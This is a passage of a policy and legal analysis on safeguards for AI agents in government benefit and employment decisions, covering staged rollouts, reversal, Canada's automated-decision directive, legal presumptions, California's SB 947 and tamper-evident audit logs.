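A rate limit caps the number of terminations per day, which is r in the earlier formula. A limit of 200 a day would spread the campaign over 50 days and give a court time to stop most of it. The limit has to apply to the whole payment system, because an agency with 50 agents could finish in a day if each agent had its own limit. A rate limit doesn't improve the decisions themselves, so the same people will wrongly lose their benefits, though later, unless someone checks the cases or intervenes.

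### What the first 100 terminations reveal

Suppose all 10,000 cases are still in the queue when the hold ends, and 5% of them are wrong. Releasing them all at once would wrongly end 500 people's benefits. A first stage of 100 cases chosen at random would wrongly end benefits for about five people.

The agency needs to set in advance the number of errors that will stop a campaign. The pseudocode sets it at three. If reviewers reopen all 100 files and spot every error, this rule will stop a campaign with a 5% error rate 88% of the time and one with a 1% error rate 8% of the time. If reviewers miss one error in five, it will stop a campaign with a 5% error rate only 77% of the time.

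A bad campaign that passes the first check by luck will probably fail the second. A second stage of 1,000 people would contain about 50 errors at a 5% error rate and 10 at a 1% rate, so a limit of 25 errors would almost always distinguish the two. By then, about 55 people would have wrongly lost their benefits, instead of 500.

Appeals are a much worse guide than an audit, because many people never appeal and others take weeks to do so. The next table is based on invented figures, in which half the people wrongly cut off eventually appeal, and 20% of those appeals arrive within 14 days, 60% within 30, 90% within 60 and all within 90.

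| Days after release | Expected appeals from the five people wrongly cut off | Apparent error rate | Chance of no such appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 60 | 2.25 | 2.25% | 10% |
| 90 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 8% |

After two weeks, the campaign looks ten times safer than it is. If the agency relied on appeals alone at that point, the three-error rule would stop the campaign only about 1% of the time. The actual chance is even lower, because an appeal doesn't count as an error until somebody decides it.

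The agency could correct for late appeals by multiplying the two-week figure by ten. With so few people this would hardly help, because a single appeal would raise the estimate from zero errors to ten.

If the benefit is $400 a month, the alternative of holding the other 9,900 cases for 60 more days would mean paying about $7.5 million to people who aren't entitled to it. A two-week pause would cost about $1.8 million and give reviewers ample time to audit 100 files at an hour each.

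They could even do it before anyone lost a payment, and catch the mistaken decisions without harming anybody. A live first stage would still be useful because it tests everything that happens after the decisions, including whether the letters reach people, whether the right payments stop, and whether other programmes react in ways nobody planned.

An audit of a small sample can find no errors even when there are many. If nearly 300 of the 10,000 terminations were wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten were wrong, the agency would have to check about 2,600 randomly chosen files and find no errors.

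The agency also has to choose the cases for the first stage at random. Suppose 9,000 cases are simple, with a 1% error rate, and 1,000 are complicated, with a 41% error rate. The overall rate is still 5%. If the agency starts with 100 simple cases, it will see one error on average and will usually go ahead.

Even a randomly selected stage can miss an error that affects a small group. If the AI agent misreads one employer's payslips and this affects 50 of the 10,000 people, there is a 60% chance that none of them will be in the first 100. The agency can reduce this risk by adding cases from groups it has reason to worry about, such as people with irregular pay, and counting them separately.

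The UK's child benefit checks were a loose form of staged rollout, but HMRC changed the process so much after the pilot that the pilot's error rate no longer applied. A campaign should return to its first stage after a change that large, or after a switch to a new version of the AI model.

HMRC also didn't set an error rate at which it would stop. If it had set a limit beforehand of one wrongful suspension in ten, the pilot would have failed, because nearly four in ten were wrongful.

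### Reversing the first stage

If the audit finds too many errors, the agency has to restart the payments and send the ones it missed. It should restore the old version of a record only if nobody has changed the record since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this safeguard on a small database. The safeguard restored the right entry when someone had later edited a different one. If someone had edited the same entry, it kept the newer version and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

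A termination may have set off other steps, and under the saga pattern mentioned earlier, each needs its own remedy. If the agency told a food programme that a woman no longer qualified, the compensating step is to send a correction and ask the programme to restore her place. The agency should write these compensating steps before the campaign starts. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model that has to work out the remedy after a failure may make up the wrong step or the wrong details.

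*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. Suppose the agency sends $400 in arrears and gets an error message back. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through while the confirmation got lost. If the software tries again, the woman might receive $800 and later a demand to repay half of it. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. But this works only if the receiving system keeps a list of the numbers, which the sender can't make it do.

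Reversal is harder when several agents work at once. One agent might end a woman's benefit, and another, detecting that she no longer receives it, might cancel her childcare subsidy. Reversing the first change won't restore the subsidy unless somebody has linked the two changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordinating such reversals as an open problem, along with effects that no later action can compensate for and the cost of storing many saved states.

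An undo function also needs limits, because a government can use it to take things away, as FEMA did with New York City's money. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running AI agents in which any compensating step would need separate authorisation. A benefits agency could sensibly approve in advance any reversal that restores a payment, and require fresh approval for any that takes money from somebody.

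Researchers have done little work on reversal. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. Most of those dealt with an agent's own memory or with unfinished tasks, and fewer dealt with undoing effects on the outside world, such as payments. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much information it lost or what it cost. The survey covers research on AI agents, so ordinary payment systems may do better, and it isn't meant to be a complete count.

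Before releasing the first 100 cases, an agency could test whether it can reverse its actions. It could end and restore payments on a few test accounts, check that every linked programme received the correction, and count the days until the money arrived.

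## Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Since April 2020, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required Canadian federal departments to assess a new automated decision system before they use it on the public. The directive is meant to require more safeguards when a system's decisions are harder to reverse and their effects last longer. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government is run.

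The directive took effect in 2019 and was last revised on 24 June 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* describes that revision as making systems more transparent, holding senior officials more accountable and improving testing and monitoring. Departments had longer to bring existing systems into line, with a deadline of 24 June 2026 according to the Button Newsletter, a company publication.

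### What the directive covers

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers decisions that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether a system makes the decision alone or only gives an officer a score or summary. It also covers a pilot as soon as the results affect a real client, so a department can't avoid an assessment by starting with a small group.

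The directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgment, whether or not they use AI. Software that adds up a bill or applies a minimum age set by law is outside it, but software that applies criteria devised by officials can be inside it. By this test, Fox's use of ChatGPT on the NEH grants would have needed an assessment. His keyword search probably would have too, because he used his own judgment to choose the words. This is a better solution to the problem of spreadsheets than New York's task force found, because a spreadsheet that ranks people by criteria an official invented is probably covered, while one that calculates what they owe is not.

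But the directive covers the choice of targets much better than the steps that carry out the decision. Sending notices and updating records are clerical tasks if a person has already made the decision. If a minister ended a whole programme by memorandum and conventional software stopped every payment overnight, the department might not need an assessment.

The directive protects federal employees as well as the public. The Button Newsletter reports that Ottawa planned in its 2025 budget to cut roughly 40,000 public service positions. A department that used an AI system to rank staff for those cuts would apparently have to assess the system first.

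The directive has some large exclusions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit as well as collecting tax, is exempt under the law that created it, so the directive would not apply to a Canadian version of HMRC's child benefit suspensions. The armed forces are also exempt, though the defence department is not. So are systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 and hasn't significantly changed since. National security systems are exempt too, although the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can.

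A department that can't meet a requirement has to explain why and seek an exception from a government-wide review board. This is stricter than the American good-cause exception, which an agency can claim for itself.

### How the score works

The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk.

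| Area | Questions | Maximum score | What the department has to describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why it wants to automate, and whom the project serves |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its results and will keep learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, including how long they last and whether they can be reversed |
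| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, its sensitivity and its accuracy |

These add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks, for instance by consulting people or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80% of those mitigation points, it takes 15% off the raw score. In whole points, the current score is

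0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 62 or more, and

raw score, if it is 61 or less.

A current score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I. Level II runs from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% upwards.

Suppose a system that proposes ending people's benefits has a raw score of 95, or 56% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the minimum needed to lower the system's level, the score falls to about 81, or 48%. The system then drops to Level II, where it may make final decisions alone.

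Rewarding careful departments is reasonable, and the deduction changes a system's impact level only when its score is fairly close to a boundary. But consulting more people doesn't make an irreversible decision easier to reverse.

Reversibility also has little weight in the questionnaire. A department that gave the highest-scoring answer to every question about impact and the kind of decision would get 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which is only Level II. The system would need about 27 more points from the other four areas before a person had to make the final decision. A system with such severe effects would probably get some of those points, for instance by using sensitive personal information. Still, the questionnaire gives more weight to a system's data than to all its possible effects on people.

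The instructions for uncertain answers are harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option" when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it isn't sure about. But on risk questions, a department that has never studied whether its decisions can be reversed could get a lower risk score than one that studied them and found them irreversible.

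### What each level requires

The 2023 version of the directive describes the effects of Level I decisions as often "reversible and brief" and those of Level II as "likely reversible and short-term". Effects at Level III "can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing", and at Level IV they are "irreversible and perpetual". The scale ties reversibility to duration, but a harm can be brief and irreversible, such as a wrongful night in a cell, or long-lasting and mostly reversible, such as a false debt that can largely be refunded years later.

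The next table lists the 2023 version's requirements and the changes proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 revision. The final revision numbers its sections differently from the draft, so it may also differ in substance.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change in the 2024 draft |
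|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert or more | One expert or more | Two experts or more | Experts also review the assessment itself |
| Notice that a system is in use | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Same as Level III | Notice at Level I too |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III | Staff can override the system at every level |
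| Explanation | General explanation online | Reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II | More detail on how the system reached its result |
| Testing before launch | For bias and unfair effects | Same | Same | Same | Adds accuracy and human rights |
| Monitoring | On a regular schedule | Same | Same | Same | Adds a record of complaints and overrides |
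| Contingency plans | None | None | Plans for when the system is unavailable | Same as Level III | Removed |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department's staff | Treasury Board | A senior official at Levels I and II |

The directive imposes no waiting period. It may require a department to tell people that it uses an automated system, but it sets no minimum time between that notice and a decision, or between a decision and its effect. Another law may require a delay for a particular benefit or job.

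Several of the requirements delay a system's launch. The department must first publish its assessment, and from Level II it must also obtain a peer review and publish the review or a summary. At Levels III and IV, it then needs higher-level approval. Outsiders can therefore read about a system before it affects anybody. But the delay happens only once, so a Level II system could end 10,000 benefits on the first morning after launch.

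Only the human decision at Levels III and IV slows down each action and so lowers r in the earlier formula. At five minutes a case, one officer would need 833 hours to make 10,000 decisions. The directive sets no minimum time, though, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would finish in 28 hours.

The rules on records, monitoring and explanations make mistakes easier to correct, because a person who knows the reasons for a refusal can see what to dispute. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision, and the 2024 draft would have required recourse options to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". But neither version requires a department to save the earlier state of a record or to keep paying a benefit during an appeal.

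Some of the other duties neither delay a decision nor make it correctable. A department has to publish information on how efficiently the system meets its goals, which may help Parliament but not someone whose payment has stopped. Contingency plans keep a service running when the software fails, but don't reverse anything the software did while it was working.

### A benefits system at Level I

One published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning system that helps sort work for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It got no deduction, so its current score stayed at 30, which put it at Level I.

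The department used an older version of the questionnaire. On today's scale, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum, which is also Level I, and 29 mitigation points would be less than half the number needed for the deduction.

At that level, the department didn't have to arrange a peer review, tell claimants about the system, or analyse how it might affect different groups of people. The department described some safeguards of its own. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file, a separate branch reviews certain issues that claimants haven't declared, and staff give priority to active claims.

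The low score seems reasonable if the system only changes the order in which officers work, but a claimant whose file goes to the back of the queue can lose money without anyone deciding against them. Suppose the system wrongly gives low priority to a claim on which the government owes a woman $600. She receives no refusal letter, and nobody has to tell her that software sorted her file, so she has little reason to ask for the recalculation that would get her the money. Notice at Level I, as the 2024 draft proposed, would help a little. Regularly checking a random sample of low-priority files would help more, because it doesn't depend on claimants noticing the problem.

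### Who checks the departments

It is difficult to know how well departments comply. They publish assessments on the Open Government Portal, but there appears to be no official list of all the systems that ought to have one, so the number published doesn't show how many are missing or late. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports that people the government consulted during the review asked for open data on compliance. The 2024 draft proposed an annual summary of what departments report.

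There also appears to be no public record of a penalty under the directive. This could mean that departments obey it, or that oversight has been too weak to catch those that don't. The 2023 version lets the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences, though the Treasury Board has a general framework for dealing with departments that break its policies.

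Someone harmed by a system that the department never assessed may be unable to enforce the directive. In *Directive*, a French-language legal article that uses this directive as its example, Mabkhout argues that such instruments guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The person can still challenge the decision through the usual appeals, and might cite the missing assessment as a sign of unfairness. A fixed waiting period set by statute would be easier to rely on.

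The most common complaint is probably that departments assess their own systems. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do similar tools in Dubai and Ghana. The government's main response is outside review, which every project at Level II or above needs under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

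However, peer review can't catch the most tempting mistake, wrongly scoring a system at Level I, because Level I systems are exempt from it. The Secretariat could address this at little cost by having outside experts rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year. After the directive's third review, the Secretariat put off the questions of scoring and of safeguards for low-impact projects to later reviews. The 2025 revision did add more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. It may also have let the Secretariat see each system earlier, since the draft would have required departments to send it a summary before launch.

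The government can fairly reply that a heavier process would discourage departments from using low-risk software that helps people. Publishing the assessments also has some value, because anyone can read the Employment Insurance assessment and question its score. The NEH's grantees, by contrast, learned of ChatGPT's role only after they sued.

### AI agents that act across several systems

The directive predates today's AI agents, but its scope fits them fairly well. The guide covers a system that makes one decision in a series leading to a final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by dividing a decision into steps. A department must also make a new assessment if it significantly changes a system, for instance by using it for another service or group of clients.

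The scoring fits linked systems less well, because it rates each project separately. Suppose a benefits agent ends a woman's payments after misreading her income. A second department's agent sees the change and cancels her rent support, and a third starts collecting the supposed overpayment. If each system scores 45%, all three are at Level II, and she could lose her income and her home without any official having to approve a decision about her. Each department may have filled in its questionnaire honestly, but none had to estimate the three systems' combined effect.

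An assessment can also become outdated between reviews, because an administrator can give an agent access to a new database in a few minutes. A department assesses a system before launch and then reviews the assessment on a schedule it chooses. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where a system handles many cases or its environment changes quickly, but it sets no interval.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the government by the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. A safety case would suit an agent that can end benefits in several programmes, because the department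 would have to explain how it had ruled out a chain of errors like the one above. For software that only sorts files, a safety case would probably not be worth the effort.

A smaller change would be to assess an agent's permissions as well as its purpose. A department would have to redo the assessment before giving an agent permission to stop a payment, alter a shared record or trigger another department's system. The Secretariat could probably require this without a new directive, by adding such permissions to the guide's list of significant modifications.

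## Legal presumptions against irreversible automated action

If a Canadian department skips its impact assessment and then stops someone's benefit, that person still has to show that the decision was wrong. Under a legal presumption, a court or appeals board would instead treat an irreversible automated action as unlawful or void unless the agency proved it had met conditions set in advance.

American courts usually start from the opposite assumption, known as the presumption of regularity. They assume officials have done their jobs properly until someone produces clear evidence that they haven't. This disadvantages people whose only evidence is a form letter. Under a presumption against the government, the NEH's failure to mention ChatGPT in its first record of the decision would have helped its grantees.

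### Burden of proof, invalidity and bans

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Shifting it to the agency should make an early injunction easier to win, but the action still stays in force until a reviewer rules. Federal law already puts the burden on the agency for many dismissals. At the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency generally has to prove the facts behind its decision, but only after the employee has been dismissed, and most probationary employees can't appeal to the Board.

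Treating the action as invalid by default is stronger, because the action has no legal effect until the agency has met the conditions. If an agency stopped a woman's benefit without meeting them, she would still be entitled to every payment. She might not receive the money, though, because the payment software would keep skipping her until somebody changed her entry.

O'Keefe proposes a ban on high-risk uses of AI. The ban would apply no matter how good an agency's evidence was, and only Congress could lift it. This may be suitable for disclosing secret data, which nobody can undo, but it would work badly for benefits because the agency would have to end every payment by hand, including payments to people who had died.

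### A model rule and two trials

The model rule below combines a burden of proof with a default of invalidity. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Software chose the people affected or carried out the action, and the action takes away a payment, job, licence or legal status |
| Irreversible | After 60 days, the agency could neither restore nor adequately compensate for the main effects on a typical person in the group |
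| Rebuttal | The agency proves that it gave 30 days' notice with individual reasons, that an official with the power to refuse examined the evidence, and that an audit of a random sample found fewer than 2% of decisions wrong |
| Exception | In an emergency, the agency may hold a payment or suspend access for ten working days, and for longer only if an outside reviewer agrees |
| Consequence | The action has no legal effect, and the agency must restore everyone in the batch within two working days |

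The 60 days stand for the time a reviewer might need.

Suppose an AI agent stops a means-tested benefit of $600 a month for 10,000 people and emails them the same day. The agency would argue that it can restore the money at any time. But after 60 days many people with few savings will have borrowed or fallen behind on rent, and the agency would have to prove that the typical recipient had not suffered serious lasting harm. If it had never studied the question, it would fail to prove this, whereas Canada's questionnaire gives an unknown risk the lowest score. The agency also gave no advance notice, so a court could rule for all 10,000 people after reading one of the emails.

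If 5% of the decisions were wrong, the ruling would require the agency to restore benefits to 500 people who are entitled to them and 9,500 who aren't. Paying those 9,500 would cost $5.7 million a month. The agency could immediately restart the process with proper notice, so it would have spent much of this money anyway had it followed the rule. The extra cost comes from the time between the first attempt and the ruling.

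Deciding each case separately would avoid paying the 9,500, but at an hour a case, it would keep five reviewers busy for more than a year.

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to rank its staff and gives 1,000 of them the 60 days' notice that layoffs require. The software writes individual reasons for each letter, and one official approves all 1,000 in four hours, or about 14 seconds each. The agency would have to prove that he examined the evidence, and his login records would make that difficult.

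The agency would have a better argument on irreversibility, because employees can receive back pay and the Supreme Court held in *Sampson v. Murray* that lost income is not normally irreparable. A statute would therefore need to specify that losing a job counts as irreversible once the employee has probably had to take other work. It would also need to restore employees' computer access. Otherwise they could remain legally employed while their office stayed shut, as the CFPB's leaders planned for the notice period.

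### What existing rules presume

Among the main existing rules, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to a default prohibition. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

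Article 22 has exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most here, because a legislature can use it to permit its own agencies' automated decisions. Article 22 also makes no distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions, and it protects only individuals, so it would not cover organisations such as most of the NEH's grantees.

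The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and largely reverses its default. Organisations may let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, if they tell those people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These safeguards can all operate after the decision has taken effect, so they make errors easier to correct but do not ensure human review beforehand.

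The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but creates no presumption about individual decisions. High-risk systems, which include many used to revoke public benefits or dismiss workers, must allow people to understand, override and stop them. The Act doesn't void a decision made without such oversight. The EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits and employment decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

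Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the duties will work well for AI agents even then. They argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when it is deployed, and that many agents won't count as high-risk. They also think the Act's approach to oversight fits poorly with systems designed to run largely without people.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI, M-25-21, contains a presumption about risk. If an AI output is "a principal basis" for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit or a federal job, agencies must presume that the use is "high-impact". They must then test the system, assess its effects, monitor it and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate.

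The agency can rebut the presumption itself if an official explains in writing to its own chief AI officer why the use isn't high-impact. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must publish a summary of each such decision. If it breaks the rules without a waiver, it has to stop using the AI function, but the memorandum doesn't cancel decisions the agency has already made.

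The Department of Homeland Security has a firmer rule on paper, which bars its officials from relying solely on AI outputs to make arrests, impose civil penalties or deny benefits. In September 2026 it let its chief AI officer waive even this rule, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult colleagues, record the reasons and stay within the law. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. He objects that waivers never expire and need no notice to Congress or the public.

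### California's law on AI and dismissals

California's SB 947 comes closest to the model's burden of proof. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, claimed in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that it would be the first law of its kind in the country.

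*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) covers public employers, including every branch of state government, cities, counties and school districts, but it covers the University of California only if its regents agree. It almost certainly doesn't cover federal agencies, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government. A union contract that meets certain conditions can waive the law.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, the employer may not use it. In a legal dispute, the employer has to prove that it followed these rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

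The clause that shifts the burden applies once somebody shows that an employer used a system to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". This wording is flawed because it omits termination. "Deactivation", a word for cutting off gig workers, seems to be left over from earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) preserves. An employer could therefore argue that dismissals don't shift the burden. A court would probably disagree, since the same sentence later requires proof about "the disciplinary or termination decision".

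The law's consequences are weaker than the model's. The employer tells the employee about the system when announcing the decision, so there is no waiting period, and the law does not void improper dismissals. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that commits one violation for each of 1,000 dismissed employees would owe $500,000. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, which could close the review gap for some employees if the order came quickly.

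The next table applies each rule to the two invented campaigns, assuming the rule is already in force and the agency is within its territory.

| Rule | AI agent stops 10,000 benefits | Official approves 1,000 dismissals at 14 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Forbidden unless a law authorises it with safeguards | Probably the same, if the official relied heavily on the ranking |
| UK, 2025 Act | Usually allowed, with a right to human intervention | The same, if a court finds the approval meaningless |
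| EU AI Act | Allowed if the system meets the oversight duties | The oversight may be inadequate, but the dismissals stand |
| US, M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can grant a waiver | Presumed high-impact unless the agency decides that the review was independent |
| California, SB 947 | Not covered | Unlawful unless the employer proves that the official corroborated each result |

### A signature as a way round the rule

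Most of these rules depend on how much a person took part in the decision, so an agency can try to avoid them by having someone sign off. Michigan's MiDAS would have broken a rule against solely automated decisions, and Robodebt might have. But people took part in other cases. Fox merged the NEH spreadsheets and sent the letters himself, three lawyers claimed to have assessed the CFPB's staff, and HMRC's employees intervened in every child benefit suspension.

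According to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) August 2026 memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an AI output generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use of AI. The memorandum concerns hiring, and dismissals remain presumptively high-impact, as ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* notes.

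OPM's distinction is sound if officials actually do the review. An official who reads a whole file and reaches the same conclusion as the software has made her own decision. But the agency judges whether she did so, and it avoids testing and paperwork if it decides that she did. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer guidance but warned in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and the number they called high-impact varied widely between agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

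The Court of Justice gave a better answer in the SCHUFA case, holding that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. The UK's Act similarly requires human involvement to be "meaningful". Under both tests, formal human approval is not enough, but a court still needs evidence of what the official did.

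How often a reviewer rejects proposals is useful evidence of whether she is checking them. If 5% of an AI system's proposals are wrong and she catches four errors in five, she should reject about four files in every 100. The chance of her rejecting none of the 100 is only about 2%. An agency could also slip files with known mistakes into her queue and record how many she catches. That record is much harder to fake than written reasons, which a language model could produce for every file.

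### Leaving automation out of the trigger

"Automated" is hard to define. Karanicolas points out that "algorithmic tools" can include a handheld calculator, and that American statutes define AI in different ways. One from 2018 refers to systems that work "without significant human oversight". OMB's memo M-25-21 uses that statute's definition but adds that systems with human oversight count too. The memo excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

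People can do the same harm without software. The budget office imposed its funding freeze with only a memorandum. A rule about automation would not have covered the freeze, though losing an income harms a family just as much when an official makes the decision.

A legislature could avoid both problems by basing the trigger on scale and irreversibility. The model rule might apply whenever an agency takes something away from more than 500 people within 30 days under the same plan, however it chose them. Counting by plan would stop an agency from avoiding the rule by splitting a campaign into smaller batches. Such a trigger would probably also last longer, since Congress has had to keep adjusting the Computer Matching Act's definition of a match.

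The drawback is that large agencies routinely act against thousands of people. A programme with ten million recipients that closes 1% of its cases each month would exceed the threshold on the first day. The legislature could let such a programme prove once a year that its standing process meets the conditions, or it could apply the rule only when monthly volume exceeds three times the average of the previous 12 months. But an agency that increased its volume by 20% a month would be acting almost nine times as fast after a year without ever reaching that limit, so the rule would also need a fixed ceiling.

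A threshold also does nothing for one person whom an AI system wrongly dismisses, so individual appeals would still matter. Deciding what counts as "irreversible" would still require judgment, but because the agency has the burden of proof, doubtful cases would be decided against it. A person with a scheduled operation or eviction could ask for a faster ruling.

The use of AI would still affect how the agency could rebut the presumption. An official who chose the 500 people could explain her reasons under oath, but if a language model chose them, the agency would have to show which version it used, what instructions and data the model received, and how often it was wrong on a random sample of the same files.

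## Audit logs kept outside the agency's control

An agency can prove which AI model it used, and on what data, only if someone kept records. In the NEH case, the government's first account of its decision left out Fox's prompts and spreadsheets. The research agenda in Lawfare includes the question of how judges can be confident that they have accurate information about the executive's use of AI. One answer is that software could log each automated action as it happens, and someone outside the agency could hold the log or at least the means of checking it.

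### What the log has to record

A court reviewing an agency's decision to stop a benefit needs to find out how the agency reached it, and may then need to have it reversed. The examples come from the hypothetical benefits campaign used earlier.

| Field | Example | What a court can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | An official tells the agent to find recipients who have started work | See who wanted the action, and why |
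| Model and version | The model's name, version and settings | Have an expert test the same model |
| Data used | A copy of the payslip the agent read | Check whether the agent misread it |
| Output | "Started work on 1 January" | Hold the agency to the reason it had at the time |
| Approver | The official's name and how long she had the file open | Question her under oath |
| Execution time | 1 April, 2.14 a.m. | Check whether the notice period had ended |
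| Systems changed | The payment system and the housing database | List every place that needs correcting |
| Prior state | $400 a month, paid by bank transfer | Order the agency to restore exactly that |

The log should hold a copy of the payslip, because a link might later lead to a different version. It should also hold the model's output, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the next day, and companies withdraw old models. Conventional software, not the AI agent, should write the entries, as with the hold queue. Storage is cheap, and at two megabytes an entry, 10,000 cases would fit on a phone.

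### How an outsider can detect a changed entry

A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change almost always gives a different one. In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

The next example uses a toy hash function simple enough to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash (zero for the first entry) by three, adds the day number, and keeps the last two digits. The law in this example requires 30 days' notice before a benefit stops.

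| Entry | Event | Day | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official instructs the agent | 3 | 03 | 03 |
| 2 | Agent proposes ending the benefit | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | Agency sends notice | 20, later changed to 10 | 62 | 52 |
| 4 | Payment stops | 40 | 26 | 96 |

The agency gave only 20 days' notice, so somebody changes entry 3 to make it look like 30. Anyone who repeats the sum now gets 52 for that entry, but the log still shows 62. A more careful forger would also recalculate the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and the log would be consistent again. To catch that forger, someone outside the agency has to know that the last hash was originally 26.

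Checking one entry this way means working along the chain to the last hash, which is slow in a large log. A Merkle tree makes it quicker. The software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. With the toy function (three times the left hash plus the right one, keeping the last two digits), the original entries give this tree:

```
            81
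          /    \
        23      12
       /  \    /  \
      03  14  62  26
```

The agency immediately sends the root, 81, to an outsider. After the forgery, the tree's root comes to 21, which exposes the change.

If the woman who lost her benefit asks a court to check entry 3, the agency gives the court that entry and the hashes 14, 26 and 23. The court calculates 62, then 12, then 81, and compares 81 with the outsider's copy. The court doesn't need to see anybody else's file. Even in a log of a million entries, it would need only about 20 hashes.

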